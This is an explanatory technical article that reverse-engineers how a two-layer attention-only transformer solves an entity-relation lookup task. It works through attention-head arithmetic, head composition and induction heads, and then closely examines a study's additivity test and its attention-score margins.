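# Reverse-engineering the retrieval circuit of a two-layer attention-only transformer

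## Attention-only transformers and the lookup task

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and predicts the next token at each position. Almost all large language models are transformers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. An attention-only transformer has attention heads but no MLPs. Researchers train such models because they are simple enough to reverse-engineer.

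This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm in a network's weights, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A circuit is a part of that algorithm, consisting of a few components and the connections between them, that does one identifiable job. The circuit described here does retrieval. The prompt lists several facts and ends with a query about one of them, and the model has to return that fact's value.

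Two layers of attention can do this in two stages. At each fact, the first layer writes a vector that encodes what the fact is about and serves as its address. The second layer compares the query with these addresses and copies the value from the fact that matches. One small model, trained on invented facts about entities, implements this arrangement unusually cleanly. Understanding the evidence about this model requires knowing the arithmetic of a single attention head and, roughly, what happens when one head feeds another.

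### From tokens to the output of a head

Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector called its embedding. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt and, in many designs, adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A head writes to the stream by adding a vector, and a later head reads from it by multiplying it with a matrix. What a head adds stays there unless another component cancels it. The stream has enough dimensions for heads to use separate subspaces, so the vector at one position can hold information about several other tokens without much interference.

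Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, and it uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

These vectors have $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, usually far fewer than the residual stream (64 against 768 in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained). The head then scores each earlier position $j$ from the standpoint of position $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

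$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}.$$

The sum runs over only the current position and earlier ones, because the model cannot use later positions. The weights are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, so a position that scores 5 higher than another receives about 148 times the weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out of their formulas, which is harmless because a constant can be absorbed into $W_Q$.

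Last, the head averages the values with these weights and uses its fourth matrix to bring the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O z_i.$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The intermediate vector $z_i$ is convenient to measure because the head's result is still separate from the outputs of other heads. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the token with the highest logit.

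Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, and their outputs are added together. Textbooks usually describe this step as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and obtain the same sum. A good deal of later work relies on this equivalence, because it lets an experimenter remove or replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

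### Where a head looks and what it copies

Substituting the definitions into each other gives a more compact form:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, and so do the output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there and how the copy changes the output.

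The justification is a thought experiment. If we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step discussed below). All the nonlinearity of an attention-only model therefore comes from how it computes the attention weights.

The split also explains a characteristic error. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, and its OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the predicted word. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models. One head on raw embeddings cannot freely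 represent a condition on three tokens at once, and retrieval from a list of facts is a condition on several tokens.

### Composition and the sum of paths

Unlike first-layer heads, second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. An earlier head can therefore feed a later one in three ways. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, so the later head uses information from elsewhere in the prompt to choose where to attend. In K-composition, the output enters the keys, so the later head can find a position by something other than the token there. In V-composition, the output enters the values, so the later head passes on information that has already been moved once. Of the three, only V-composition leaves the later head's attention weights unchanged.

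With the attention weights frozen, the logits of a two-layer attention-only model expand into a sum. Let $a$ stand for a first-layer head, $b$ for a second-layer head, and $x^{0}$ for the residual stream before the first layer:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U \Big[ x^{0}_i + \sum_{a}\sum_{m} A^{a}_{im} W^{a}_{OV} x^{0}_m + \sum_{b}\sum_{j} A^{b}_{ij} W^{b}_{OV} x^{0}_j + \sum_{a,b}\sum_{j,m} A^{b}_{ij} A^{a}_{jm} W^{b}_{OV} W^{a}_{OV} x^{0}_m \Big].$$

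Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first term follows the residual stream directly, each term in the two middle sums passes through a single head, and each term in the final sum passes through one head in each layer, which is V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call these two-head paths virtual attention heads. A model with two heads per layer has nine paths: one direct, four through single heads, and four through pairs of heads.

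The scores of a second-layer head expand in the same way. Write $h^{a}_i$ for what first-layer head $a$ adds at position $i$. Up to the constant factor,

$$s^{b}_{ij} \propto \Big(x^{0}_i + \sum_a h^{a}_i\Big)^{T} W^{b}_{QK} \Big(x^{0}_j + \sum_a h^{a}_j\Big).$$

With two first-layer heads, the query and key sides each have three contributions, and multiplying them out gives nine terms for each second-layer head. One term involves only the raw embeddings and is the only one a one-layer model has. The other eight depend on Q-composition, K-composition or both.

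An MLP would prevent this expansion into a sum over paths. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into a sum over its parts. Freezing the attention weights makes attention layers linear, but no similar trick works for MLPs. Leaving MLPs out omits about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply each time a layer reads from the residual stream, is a smaller complication. It subtracts the vector's mean, which is linear, and then divides by the vector's spread, which is not. The division scales all paths through that point by the same number, so the expansion still holds, but the relative weights of paths through different layers become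 hard to compare.

To see which of the connections in the expansion one trained two-layer model used, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices of earlier and later heads interact. For K-composition, the measure is the size of the product $W^{b}_{QK}W^{a}_{OV}$ relative to the sizes of its two factors, minus what random matrices of the same shape would give. They first reported K-composition from a single first-layer head and almost no other composition. They later corrected this result because a software bug had made their diagram sensitive to one specific pattern and insensitive to others. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, but it has more composition, including another first-layer head that feeds two of the second-layer heads. In a separate test, they removed the two-head paths from the computation while keeping the attention weights fixed, and found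 that V-composition contributed little to that model's predictions.

### Why lookup takes two stages

The strong K-composition in that model supports a mechanism called the induction head. If a sequence contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B the more likely continuation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language cannot help. The induction head is in the second layer and uses the output of a previous-token head in the first, which copies the identity of each token into the next position. The position of B therefore encodes A as well as B. At the later A, the induction head's query encodes A, and its key at each position encodes the preceding token. The query matches the key at B, and the OV circuit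 copies B to the output.

The search depends on the earlier step because, before any attention, the residual stream at B contains only the embedding of B and perhaps its position. The residual stream at the later A likewise contains the embedding of A. The attention score between them depends only on these two vectors, so it is the same whether A or some other token preceded B. A head must first copy the identity of A to the position of B, and only a head in a later layer can use that information. Olsson and colleagues accordingly note that induction heads do not occur in one-layer models. This argument is an intuition about one mechanism and does not prove that all retrieval needs two layers. Some differently posed lookup tasks do have one-layer solutions.

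Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give the same reason for needing two layers, and they also read the mechanism directly from the weights. They trained a two-layer attention-only model, with one head per layer, on lists of item-label pairs that end in a query item whose label the model must supply. They left out the MLPs as "neither necessary nor useful" for the task. Because the model had only 32 vocabulary tokens and 32 positions, they could lay out the score that every token or position gives to every other. Each layer had one dominant pattern. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second attends to the position where the first layer has copied a matching token, and the output layer returns the token found there.

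They then simplified the architecture so that each layer's output is stored beside the earlier contents of the stream instead of being added to them. They proved that if this version's weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions. In experiments, only three of these grew large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the query item attend to the label that has retrieved the same item, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers let only these three change, the model learned the task along almost the same curve, but slightly faster. This is good evidence that the two-stage mechanism is enough for the task and that ordinary training finds it. It is weaker evidence about large models, which have MLPs and many more heads. Olsson and colleagues similarly regard their evidence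 that induction heads account for most in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text to predict later text) as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large ones.

### The entity-binding task

In an item-label list, a model can use one token to find another, but facts about the world usually have more structure. After "Alice lives in Paris; Bob lives in London", a model must keep track of which person goes with which city, and if the text also mentions where Alice works, her name alone is not enough to determine the answer. *Investigating Relational Composition* describes a small transformer trained on an artificial version of this problem. The goal was to learn how a model builds the vector that ties an entity to its attribute, which studies of binding in language models had only partly explained.

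Each prompt contains five to eight facts. A fact consists of four tokens: an entity, a relation, a second entity that serves as the value, and a comma, or E1 R E2 , for short. The query follows in the form R E1 ? and the correct output is the matching E2. A prompt with five facts might look like this, with invented symbols for entities and relations:

`e17 r3 e52 , e08 r3 e61 , e17 r9 e24 , e40 r1 e75 , e33 r7 e90 , r3 e17 ?`

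The answer is e52. The other four facts are distractors. Two of them partly match the query, because e08 r3 e61 has the same relation and e17 r9 e24 has the same entity. Prompts in this format are 23 to 35 tokens long.

The model has two layers with two heads each, no MLPs, and a residual stream of width 256. The team trained it on 16 million synthetic samples until it reached 100 per cent accuracy on validation and test data, then analysed it on 8,000 held-out prompts. The team mentions 100 possible values and 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, which would fit a vocabulary of 100 entities and ten relations. If any combination can take any value, there are 100,000 possible facts and some $10^{25}$ ways to fill a five-fact prompt, so the training samples cover only a tiny fraction of them. The model would then have to use a general procedure to get a perfect score on new prompts, because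 it could not have memorised the answers. An error-free run on 8,000 prompts puts the true error rate below roughly 0.04 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The write-up does not say how the team drew the facts for each prompt, which affects how hard the test is. If the team drew entities uniformly and independently from a pool of 100, only about one prompt in twenty would contain a distractor with the queried entity. In the rest, the entity alone would identify the right fact, so a model that used only the entity would still answer about 97 per cent of all prompts correctly. The score of 100 per cent therefore implies that the model uses both the entity and the relation, provided that the test set included prompts with such a distractor.

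The write-up is an undated blog post, not peer reviewed, about a project in the Algoverse Fellowship, a research training programme. Its author worked with Susie Park and Kushal Jain, mentored by Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, and calls it the first full project in mechanistic interpretability for the three of them. The post reports on one trained model. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a later paper, is probably by the same team. Its abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the same architecture, task and circuit, with the same perfect accuracy. Both accounts also report that the sum of an entity part and a relation part can explain 99.8 per cent of the variation in the addresses. They very likely describe the same experiment, so their agreement is not a replication.

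A small attention-only transformer that has to represent relations can learn solutions other than the one in this model. In the model studied in *Order by Scale*, a paper on the NeurIPS conference website, the order of related items depends on the relative magnitude of the vectors that represent them. Theory had predicted that it would depend on a difference in direction.

### How the task differs from induction

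The query reverses the order of entity and relation. According to *Investigating Relational Composition*, this keeps the task from being too similar to the pattern completion that induction heads perform. If the prompt ended in e17 r3, an induction head could match an earlier r3, ideally one preceded by e17, and copy the next token, which is the answer. When the prompt ends in r3 e17, the same head matches an earlier e17 and copies the token after it, which is a relation and always wrong.

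The question mark matters at least as much as the reversal. In an induction task, the last token of the prompt is the search term, and its embedding can go straight into the query of the second-layer head, so K-composition is sufficient. In the lookup task, the last token is the same question mark in every prompt. Its embedding contains nothing about e17 or r3, so a second-layer query computed from it alone would give the same scores whatever the question was. A first-layer head has to collect the entity and the relation from the two preceding positions and write them at the question mark, where the second layer can use them in its query. This Q-composition would be necessary even if the question kept the order of the facts.

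The facts need K-composition for the same reason as in induction, except that the model must gather two tokens instead of one. The trained model gathers them at the comma. The comma's embedding is also the same in every fact, and its position carries no information about content, so anything else that distinguishes one comma from another must come from the first layer. The important terms among the nine in the second layer's scores must therefore have first-layer output on both sides, comparing a description of the question at the question mark with a description of the fact at the comma.

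The two descriptions also lie at different distances from the place where the model assembles them. The relation is two tokens before both the comma and the question mark, but the entity is three tokens before the comma and only one before the question mark. A head that attended to fixed offsets, like the previous-token head of an induction circuit, would collect the wrong tokens at one of these two positions.

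An induction head attends to the token it is about to copy, so the value is already in place. In the entity-binding model, the second layer attends to a comma, and the value E2 sits one position earlier. Another first-layer head has to move E2 to the comma before the second layer can carry it to the question mark. This is V-composition, which contributed little in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. The task does not require it, since the model could have gathered the entity and the relation at E2 and copied the value from there. In the trained network, one first-layer head (the address head) instead collects the entity and the relation at the comma, and another (the content head) moves the value there.

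## How the first layer builds an address for each fact

At the comma after the fact e17 r3 e52, the address head writes a vector that encodes e17 and r3, and the content head writes one that encodes e52. Write $v_E$ and $v_R$ for the value vectors that the address head computes from the entity and the relation, and $v'_{E2}$ for the value vector that the content head computes from the last token of the fact. In the simplest case, the two heads' results at the comma are

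$$z^{\text{address}} = \alpha\, v_{E} + \beta\, v_R + c, \qquad z^{\text{content}} = v'_{E2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the attention weights on the entity and the relation, and $c$ is whatever the head picks up from other tokens, such as the comma itself.

### Telling what a head does

A convincing account of a head needs both its attention pattern and its result $z$. The attention pattern shows which tokens the head could be copying, but the value matrix may discard most of the information in them. The result $z$ shows the information that remains. Since the same entity can occur several times in a prompt, $z$ alone may not identify which token that information came from.

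The simplest address identifies a single token. The previous-token head of an induction circuit writes one at every position, and its attention pattern is easy to recognise. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) followed this head through training. Each prompt is a sequence of random Gaussian vectors, drawn independently except that the last one, the query, correlates with one earlier vector at a random position. The model must output the vector that follows the match, up to a fixed linear map and some noise. Because every prompt contains new vectors, the model cannot memorise associations and can find the match only through the correlation.

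The researchers used each head's attention to compute two scores, one for previous-token heads and one for induction heads. A perfect previous-token head scores near 1. In a two-layer model, both scores stayed near their random baselines while the loss was flat, then rose to nearly 1 just as the loss fell. The previous-token head always appeared in an earlier layer than the induction head. The researchers varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the prompt length up to 1,024, and every model that solved the task had high scores. This timing is correlational. To test more directly what the heads do, Gonon and colleagues froze a trained model's attention blocks and fitted only new input and output embeddings for Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that its heads copy and match vectors regardless of what the vectors represent.

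In the first layer of the entity-binding model, a previous-token score would find the content head but miss the address head. The token before a comma is E2, so the content head should score near 1 at commas. The address head should score near 0 there because it attends to the tokens two and three positions back. Finding it by attention alone would require a score for each offset, computed separately at commas and at the question mark.

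*Investigating Relational Composition* includes no attention patterns and identifies the two heads by their results. Linear classifiers can read the entity (E1) and the relation from the address head's result at the comma, but they can read E2 only from the content head's result. If E1 and E2 come from the same vocabulary, the address head's value matrix cannot easily preserve an entity in one position and erase it in the other, so the absence of E2 from that head's result means that the head gives E2's position almost no weight. The write-up does not report whether the content head's result also contains E1 or the relation, so the same check cannot be made for that head.

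How the address head finds the right tokens is an open question, but the prompt format allows a simple answer. Every fact takes up four positions, so the prompt divides into blocks of four, and the question R E1 ? starts a new block. The first two positions of a block hold the entity and the relation in a fact, and the same pair in reverse order in the question. A head that always attends to these two positions in the current block would collect the right pair at both the comma and the question mark, even though the distances differ. Its attention would depend only on position, not on the tokens.

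### The additivity test

A vector can encode a combination of entity and relation in different ways. It could be one entry in a table of 1,000 unrelated vectors, or it could consist of one part for the entity and another for the relation. To distinguish these, the team collected the address head's result at every comma in the test prompts and averaged it for each of the 1,000 combinations. They compared the averages with the prediction

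$$\bar z_{ER} \approx \mu + f_E + g_R,$$

in which all combinations share $\mu$, all facts about the same entity share $f_E$, and all facts with the same relation share $g_R$. With every combination weighted equally, the best fit takes $\mu$ as the mean of all 1,000 vectors, $f_E$ as the mean over the combinations containing $E$ minus $\mu$, and $g_R$ as the corresponding difference for the relation.

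The prediction explained 99.8 per cent of the variance between combinations:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{E,R} \lVert \bar z_{ER} - (\mu + f_E + g_R)\rVert^2}{\sum_{E,R} \lVert \bar z_{ER} - \mu \rVert^2} = 0.998.$$

The cosine similarity between actual and predicted vectors was 0.9996 on average and 0.9921 in the worst case (an angle of about 7 degrees). This agreement is far above what chance would produce. With 100 entities and ten relations, the fit has 108 independent vectors to adjust besides the mean, out of 999, so it would explain about 11 per cent of the variance in a table of unrelated random vectors.

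The cosines are weaker evidence than the explained variance, because a large shared $\mu$ makes all addresses nearly parallel and keeps the cosines high even when the other two parts contain errors. If the team had subtracted $\mu$ before computing the cosines, 0.2 per cent unexplained variance would normally give a mean of about 0.999. The reported mean is higher, so they probably left $\mu$ in.

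It also matters that the test uses averages, because the second layer reads individual addresses, which may vary more. If prompts of five to eight facts are equally common, the 8,000 test prompts contain about 52,000 commas, or about 52 for each combination. Averaging over these removes any variation caused by the fact's place in the prompt or by the other facts around it.

### Why the result is close to forced

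The formula for the address head's result is already a sum. Suppose that the attention weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every fact, and that the other contents of the prompt do not depend on the combination in question. Averaging over prompts then gives

$$\bar z_{ER} = \alpha\, v_E + \beta\, v_R + \bar c.$$

This has exactly the form of the prediction, with $f_E$ equal to $\alpha v_E$ and $g_R$ equal to $\beta v_R$, apart from constants that go into $\mu$. The fit would explain 100 per cent of the variance whatever the model had learned about entities and relations, even if the value vectors were random.

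The argument works because the head is in the first layer, where no earlier head has mixed information between positions, so each value vector depends only on one token and its position. Layer normalisation would not change this, since it rescales each position by that position's own spread.

Additivity can fail in such a head only if the attention weights depend on the tokens. For example, if the head gives the relation a weight of 0.4 when the entity is e17 and 0.5 when it is e08, replacing r3 with r9 moves the address by $0.4\,(v_{r9} - v_{r3})$ for e17 and by $0.5\,(v_{r9} - v_{r3})$ for e08. No single part $g_R$ can produce both shifts. Even then, the head's output is always a weighted average of value vectors, so it cannot produce an arbitrary vector for each combination. The write-up correctly concludes that the model did not learn to do this, but the architecture made it impossible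 regardless of training.

The test measures how steady the attention is. This can be estimated by assuming that the head divides its attention about evenly between the entity and the relation, and that the value vectors of entities vary about as much as those of relations. If the weight on the entity then varies between combinations with standard deviation $\sigma$, the additive fit leaves a share of roughly $2\sigma^2$ unexplained. A share of 0.2 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Some of the 0.2 per cent is probably noise in the averages, so the true variation may be smaller. This steadiness is a real finding about the trained model, since the architecture allows attention to depend on tokens, but it is much more modest than the discovery of a compositional code would be.

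The test would be far more informative in a model with MLPs, which can combine the tokens that the heads have collected. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives an example. It translates trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One of its models has two layers with four heads each and copies sequences of 16 symbols in which no pair of neighbours occurs twice. In the extracted program, two first-layer heads fetch earlier tokens, and the first-layer MLP forms the Cartesian product of these tokens and the current one. The result has over 4,000 dimensions, each representing one combination of three tokens. The program solves the task with 92 per cent accuracy, so it approximates the network well but not exactly.

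The address head could not write a table that gives each combination of entity and relation its own dimension. For 1,000 combinations coded that way, the additive fit would explain only about 11 per cent of the variance, as it would for random vectors. If the fit explained close to 99.8 per cent after an MLP, that would therefore show that training had produced a sum even though a table was available.

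### When a sum loses order

Adding vectors discards their order. Suppose one head has to record both people in "Alice likes Bob" and gives them equal weight. Its output contains $\tfrac12 v_{\text{Alice}} + \tfrac12 v_{\text{Bob}}$, and "Bob likes Alice" gives the same vector. Position embeddings do not help, because the head applies one matrix to the sum of each token's embedding and its position's embedding, so the position parts add up to the same total in either order.

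Losing the token order does no harm in the entity-binding model's address, because the two tokens come from different vocabularies. A sum of e17 and r3 can only mean that e17 is the entity and r3 the relation. Losing the order may even help, because the question names the relation before the entity. If the head weights both tokens equally, the fact e17 r3 and the question r3 e17 produce the same description apart from a constant, so the model needs no mechanism to undo the reversal.

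E1 and E2 are different, because both are entities. If one head added them together with equal weight, e17 r3 e52 and e52 r3 e17 would be indistinguishable. The trained model sends E2 through another head, which is an instance of a general remedy. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss it as additive matrix binding. It represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ by

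$$r = Ax + By,$$

with two different fixed matrices. If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices (roughly, random rotations), they send the same item in directions that are nearly perpendicular. To check whether $x$ contains some feature $v_i$, one takes the inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$:

$$\langle r, Av_i\rangle = \langle x, v_i\rangle + \langle By, Av_i\rangle \approx \langle x, v_i\rangle.$$

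The first step uses the fact that $A$ preserves inner products, and the second uses the fact that the two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular. Taking an inner product with $Bv_i$ reads out $y$ in the same way. Each matrix thus defines a slot where one item can be stored and retrieved. The method extends to longer lists, but each added slot increases the interference between directions.

The two first-layer heads correspond to $A$ and $B$, since each sends a token through its own $W_{OV}$. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that this parallel is inexact. A single head's matrix has low rank, so it cannot preserve every direction, and nothing guarantees that training will keep the outputs of different heads apart. The entity-binding model has enough dimensions to keep them apart. With 100 entities and ten relations, the address head needs at most 110 independent directions and the content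 head 100, while the residual stream has 256. A language model has to represent far more items than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each item an independent direction.

A single head can also preserve order if its weights are unequal. If the head writes $\alpha x + \beta y$, swapping the items changes the result by $(\alpha - \beta)(x - y)$, which is zero only when the weights or the items are equal. A later component can then recover the order from which item has the larger weight. The abstract of *Order by Scale* reports such a code in an attention-only transformer trained in a deliberately constrained setting, and describes it as the first controlled demonstration of order by relative magnitude in this architecture. Earlier work found codes based on absolute magnitude in recurrent networks.

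*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* probably studies the same model, and its abstract gives more of the design. The task is ordered bigram copying, in which the model reproduces two tokens in the right order, and the model has no separate feature for order. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations had one feature whose strength tracked how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. Rescaling this feature swapped the two tokens in 49.8 per cent of all outputs, and in 77.8 per cent of those for which the feature was active. The intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that changing only the feature's magnitude can reverse the output order. The correlation requires the attention weights to vary between inputs, so the additive fit should work less well in that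 model than in the entity-binding model.

The additivity test cannot distinguish these schemes, because a plain sum, an unevenly weighted sum and a sum through two matrices (matrix binding) all consist of one part that depends only on $x$ and another that depends only on $y$. Comparing the vectors that the same token contributes in each role would distinguish them. The two vectors are equal in a plain sum, are parallel but differ in length in a weighted sum, and point in different directions in matrix binding. This comparison is impossible for the entity-binding address because no token serves as both an entity and a relation.

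Tensor products fail the additivity test. They represent a pair of vectors by every product $x_a y_b$ of a number from the first and a number from the second, which keeps both the order and the pairing explicit. The result is large, since two vectors of width 256 give 65,536 numbers. Holographic representations instead combine the vectors by circular convolution, which keeps the original width but allows only approximate recovery. A first-layer head with steady attention cannot write either representation, because its output contains no products of tokens.

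*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual paper, nevertheless interprets attention as an approximate form of such binding. Keys represent roles, values represent their fillers, and the attention weights retrieve the filler whose role matches the query. In the entity-binding model, the address would be the role and the content the filler. The model does not need to multiply them together, because each fact has its own comma, and these separate positions keep each address paired with its content. If the model added the addresses and contents of all facts into a single vector, "Alice lives in Paris; Bob lives in London" would become the same as "Alice lives in London; Bob lives in Paris".

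### Addresses of more than two tokens

Some lookups need a longer address whose tokens all come from one vocabulary. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studies order-$k$ Markov chains, which are sequences where the next token's probabilities depend on the last $k$ tokens. To predict well, a model has to find earlier places where similar tokens occurred in the same order and use what followed them.

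Their construction gives the first layer $k$ copying heads. Head $h$ ignores the tokens themselves. It assigns a large score to the position exactly $h$ steps back and a score of zero to every other position, so that as the large score grows, the softmax puts all the weight on that one position. The first head copies the previous token, the second the one before it, and so on. The model stores each result in a separate block of the residual stream, which after the first layer contains

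$$(x_i,\; x_{i-1},\; x_{i-2},\; \dots,\; x_{i-k}).$$

This is the purest form of the slot method, because the blocks do not overlap. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the vector has $(k+1)|V|$ entries, whereas a code with one entry for each combination would need $|V|^{k+1}$. For five tokens and $k = 2$, that is 15 entries instead of 125. The block $x_i$ already holds the token to be copied, so the construction does not need a content head.

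The entity-binding model handles two tokens with one head, where this construction would use two heads. The tokens come from different vocabularies, so sharing a head does not mix them up, but the head must divide its attention between two positions. A small change in scores hardly affects a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position, but in an even split, raising one of the two scores by 0.13 shifts about three percentage points of weight, as much as the whole variation estimated from the additivity test.

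D'Angelo and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with $k = 2$ and a vocabulary of five. One was a standard two-layer transformer of width 64, with MLPs and layer normalisation. In its first layer, one head learned to copy from one step back and another from two steps back, as in the construction. The attention patterns show this clearly, but not whether the MLP then turns the copied tokens into a joint code like the one in the decompiled bigram model.

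Separate slots let the second layer count partial matches. In the construction, an earlier position gets a score of $\beta_1$ if the most recent token matches and $\beta_2$ if the older one does, so each match multiplies the position's attention weight by a fixed factor. If these values are very large, only complete matches count, but moderate values let the model also use what followed partly matching contexts, which helps when complete matches are rare. On data in which contexts with the same most recent token tend to have similar continuations, a version of the construction that trained only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ did as well as the fully trained transformers. The learned $\beta$ was larger for the most recent token than for the older one. In the lookup task, however, a fact that matches only the entity or only the relation is always a distractor, so attending to it can only hurt the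 answer.

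## How the second layer matches the query and copies the value

In the example prompt, the question is r3 e17 ? and the answer is e52. At the question mark, the address head writes the same kind of vector as it does at a comma. In *Investigating Relational Composition*, linear classifiers recovered both the queried entity and the queried relation from the head's result at this position, each with 100 per cent accuracy. The second layer can build its query from this vector.

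If the address head's attention is steady, the question and the matching fact get nearly the same description, so something close to an inner product is enough to compare them.

### Two conditions in one score

At the comma of fact $j$, the address head adds $\mu + f_{E_j} + g_{R_j}$ to the residual stream. These are the three parts of the additive fit, multiplied by the head's output matrix. Write $q$ for a second-layer head's query at the question mark. Leaving out the scaling factor and everything else in the stream at the comma, the head's score for fact $j$ is

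$$s_j = q^T W_K\, \mu \;+\; q^T W_K\, f_{E_j} \;+\; q^T W_K\, g_{R_j}.$$

The first term, the shared mean, is the same for every fact. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026), so this term cannot favour one fact over another. It can still raise the scores of all the commas above those of the other tokens in the prompt, and a head that reads from commas depends on a difference of this kind.

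The second term depends only on the fact's entity and the third only on its relation. Suppose that each term is 1 if the fact agrees with the question on that part and 0 if it does not. The full match and the two half matches in the example prompt then get these scores and weights:

| Fact | Entity term | Relation term | Score | Weight at sharpness 1 | Weight at sharpness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
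| e17 r3 e52 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | over 0.999 |
| e08 r3 e61 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.00005 |
| e17 r9 e24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.00005 |

Sharpness is a factor that multiplies all scores before the softmax, and training can raise it by enlarging the query and key matrices. At sharpness 1, 42 per cent of what the head copies comes from the wrong facts. This figure leaves out the prompt's other two facts, which match nothing and score 0. Including them lowers the weight of the correct fact to 0.50 at sharpness 1 but makes almost no difference at sharpness 10.

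An additive address is therefore enough to match on two conditions, although a sum alone is not an "and". The exponential in the softmax turns the sum into a product, so each matching part multiplies the fact's weight by the same factor. The drawback is that a full match outscores a half match by only one of the two terms. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the second layer could score the full match 1 and everything else 0, and half matches would be no harder to reject than other facts.

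*When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) describes the same arithmetic in a one-layer, single-head attention-only transformer that has to find the object a command names by colour and shape. If the command asks for a red cylinder, the logit for the red cylinder contains two large summands, while the logits for a blue cylinder and a red circle contain only one each. One layer is enough because a single token already represents both attributes of an object, so the model does not have to combine them first.

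A head also needs enough dimensions to keep the entities and relations separate. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) writes the score as a bilinear form in the two residual-stream vectors, and the rank of the form's matrix is at most the head width. If the entity-binding model follows the usual design, its two heads split the width of 256 equally and have 128 dimensions each. The addresses vary in at most 110 directions, so each second-layer head could match every entity and relation without overlap.

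### What the margins mean

For each test prompt, the team computed the dot product between the query at the question mark and the key at each comma. For both second-layer heads, the correct comma had the highest score in 100 per cent of prompts. Picking a comma at random would succeed about 16 per cent of the time if prompts of five to eight facts are equally common. The correct comma's mean margin over the highest-scoring wrong comma was 103.2 for one head and 102.5 for the other.

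To convert a margin into attention weights, one has to know the head width and whether the scores already include the division by its square root. *Investigating Relational Composition* gives neither, but it calls the scores dot products, which suggests that they are unscaled. If they are, and the head width is 128, a margin of 103.2 becomes

$$\frac{103.2}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 9.1, \qquad e^{9.1} \approx 9{,}000.$$

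The correct comma then gets about 9,000 times the weight of the strongest distractor. Even if there were seven distractors that strong, its share of the attention on commas would be above 0.999. If the scores were already scaled, the ratio would be more than $10^{44}$, so in either case the correct comma gets nearly all the attention on commas for a typical prompt.

The margin may vary between prompts, since the figures are means. A prompt with an unscaled margin of 10 would also count as a correct match, but the correct comma would get only 2.4 times the attention weight of its strongest competitor. The smallest margin, or the margins in prompts with half-matching distractors, would be more informative than the mean.

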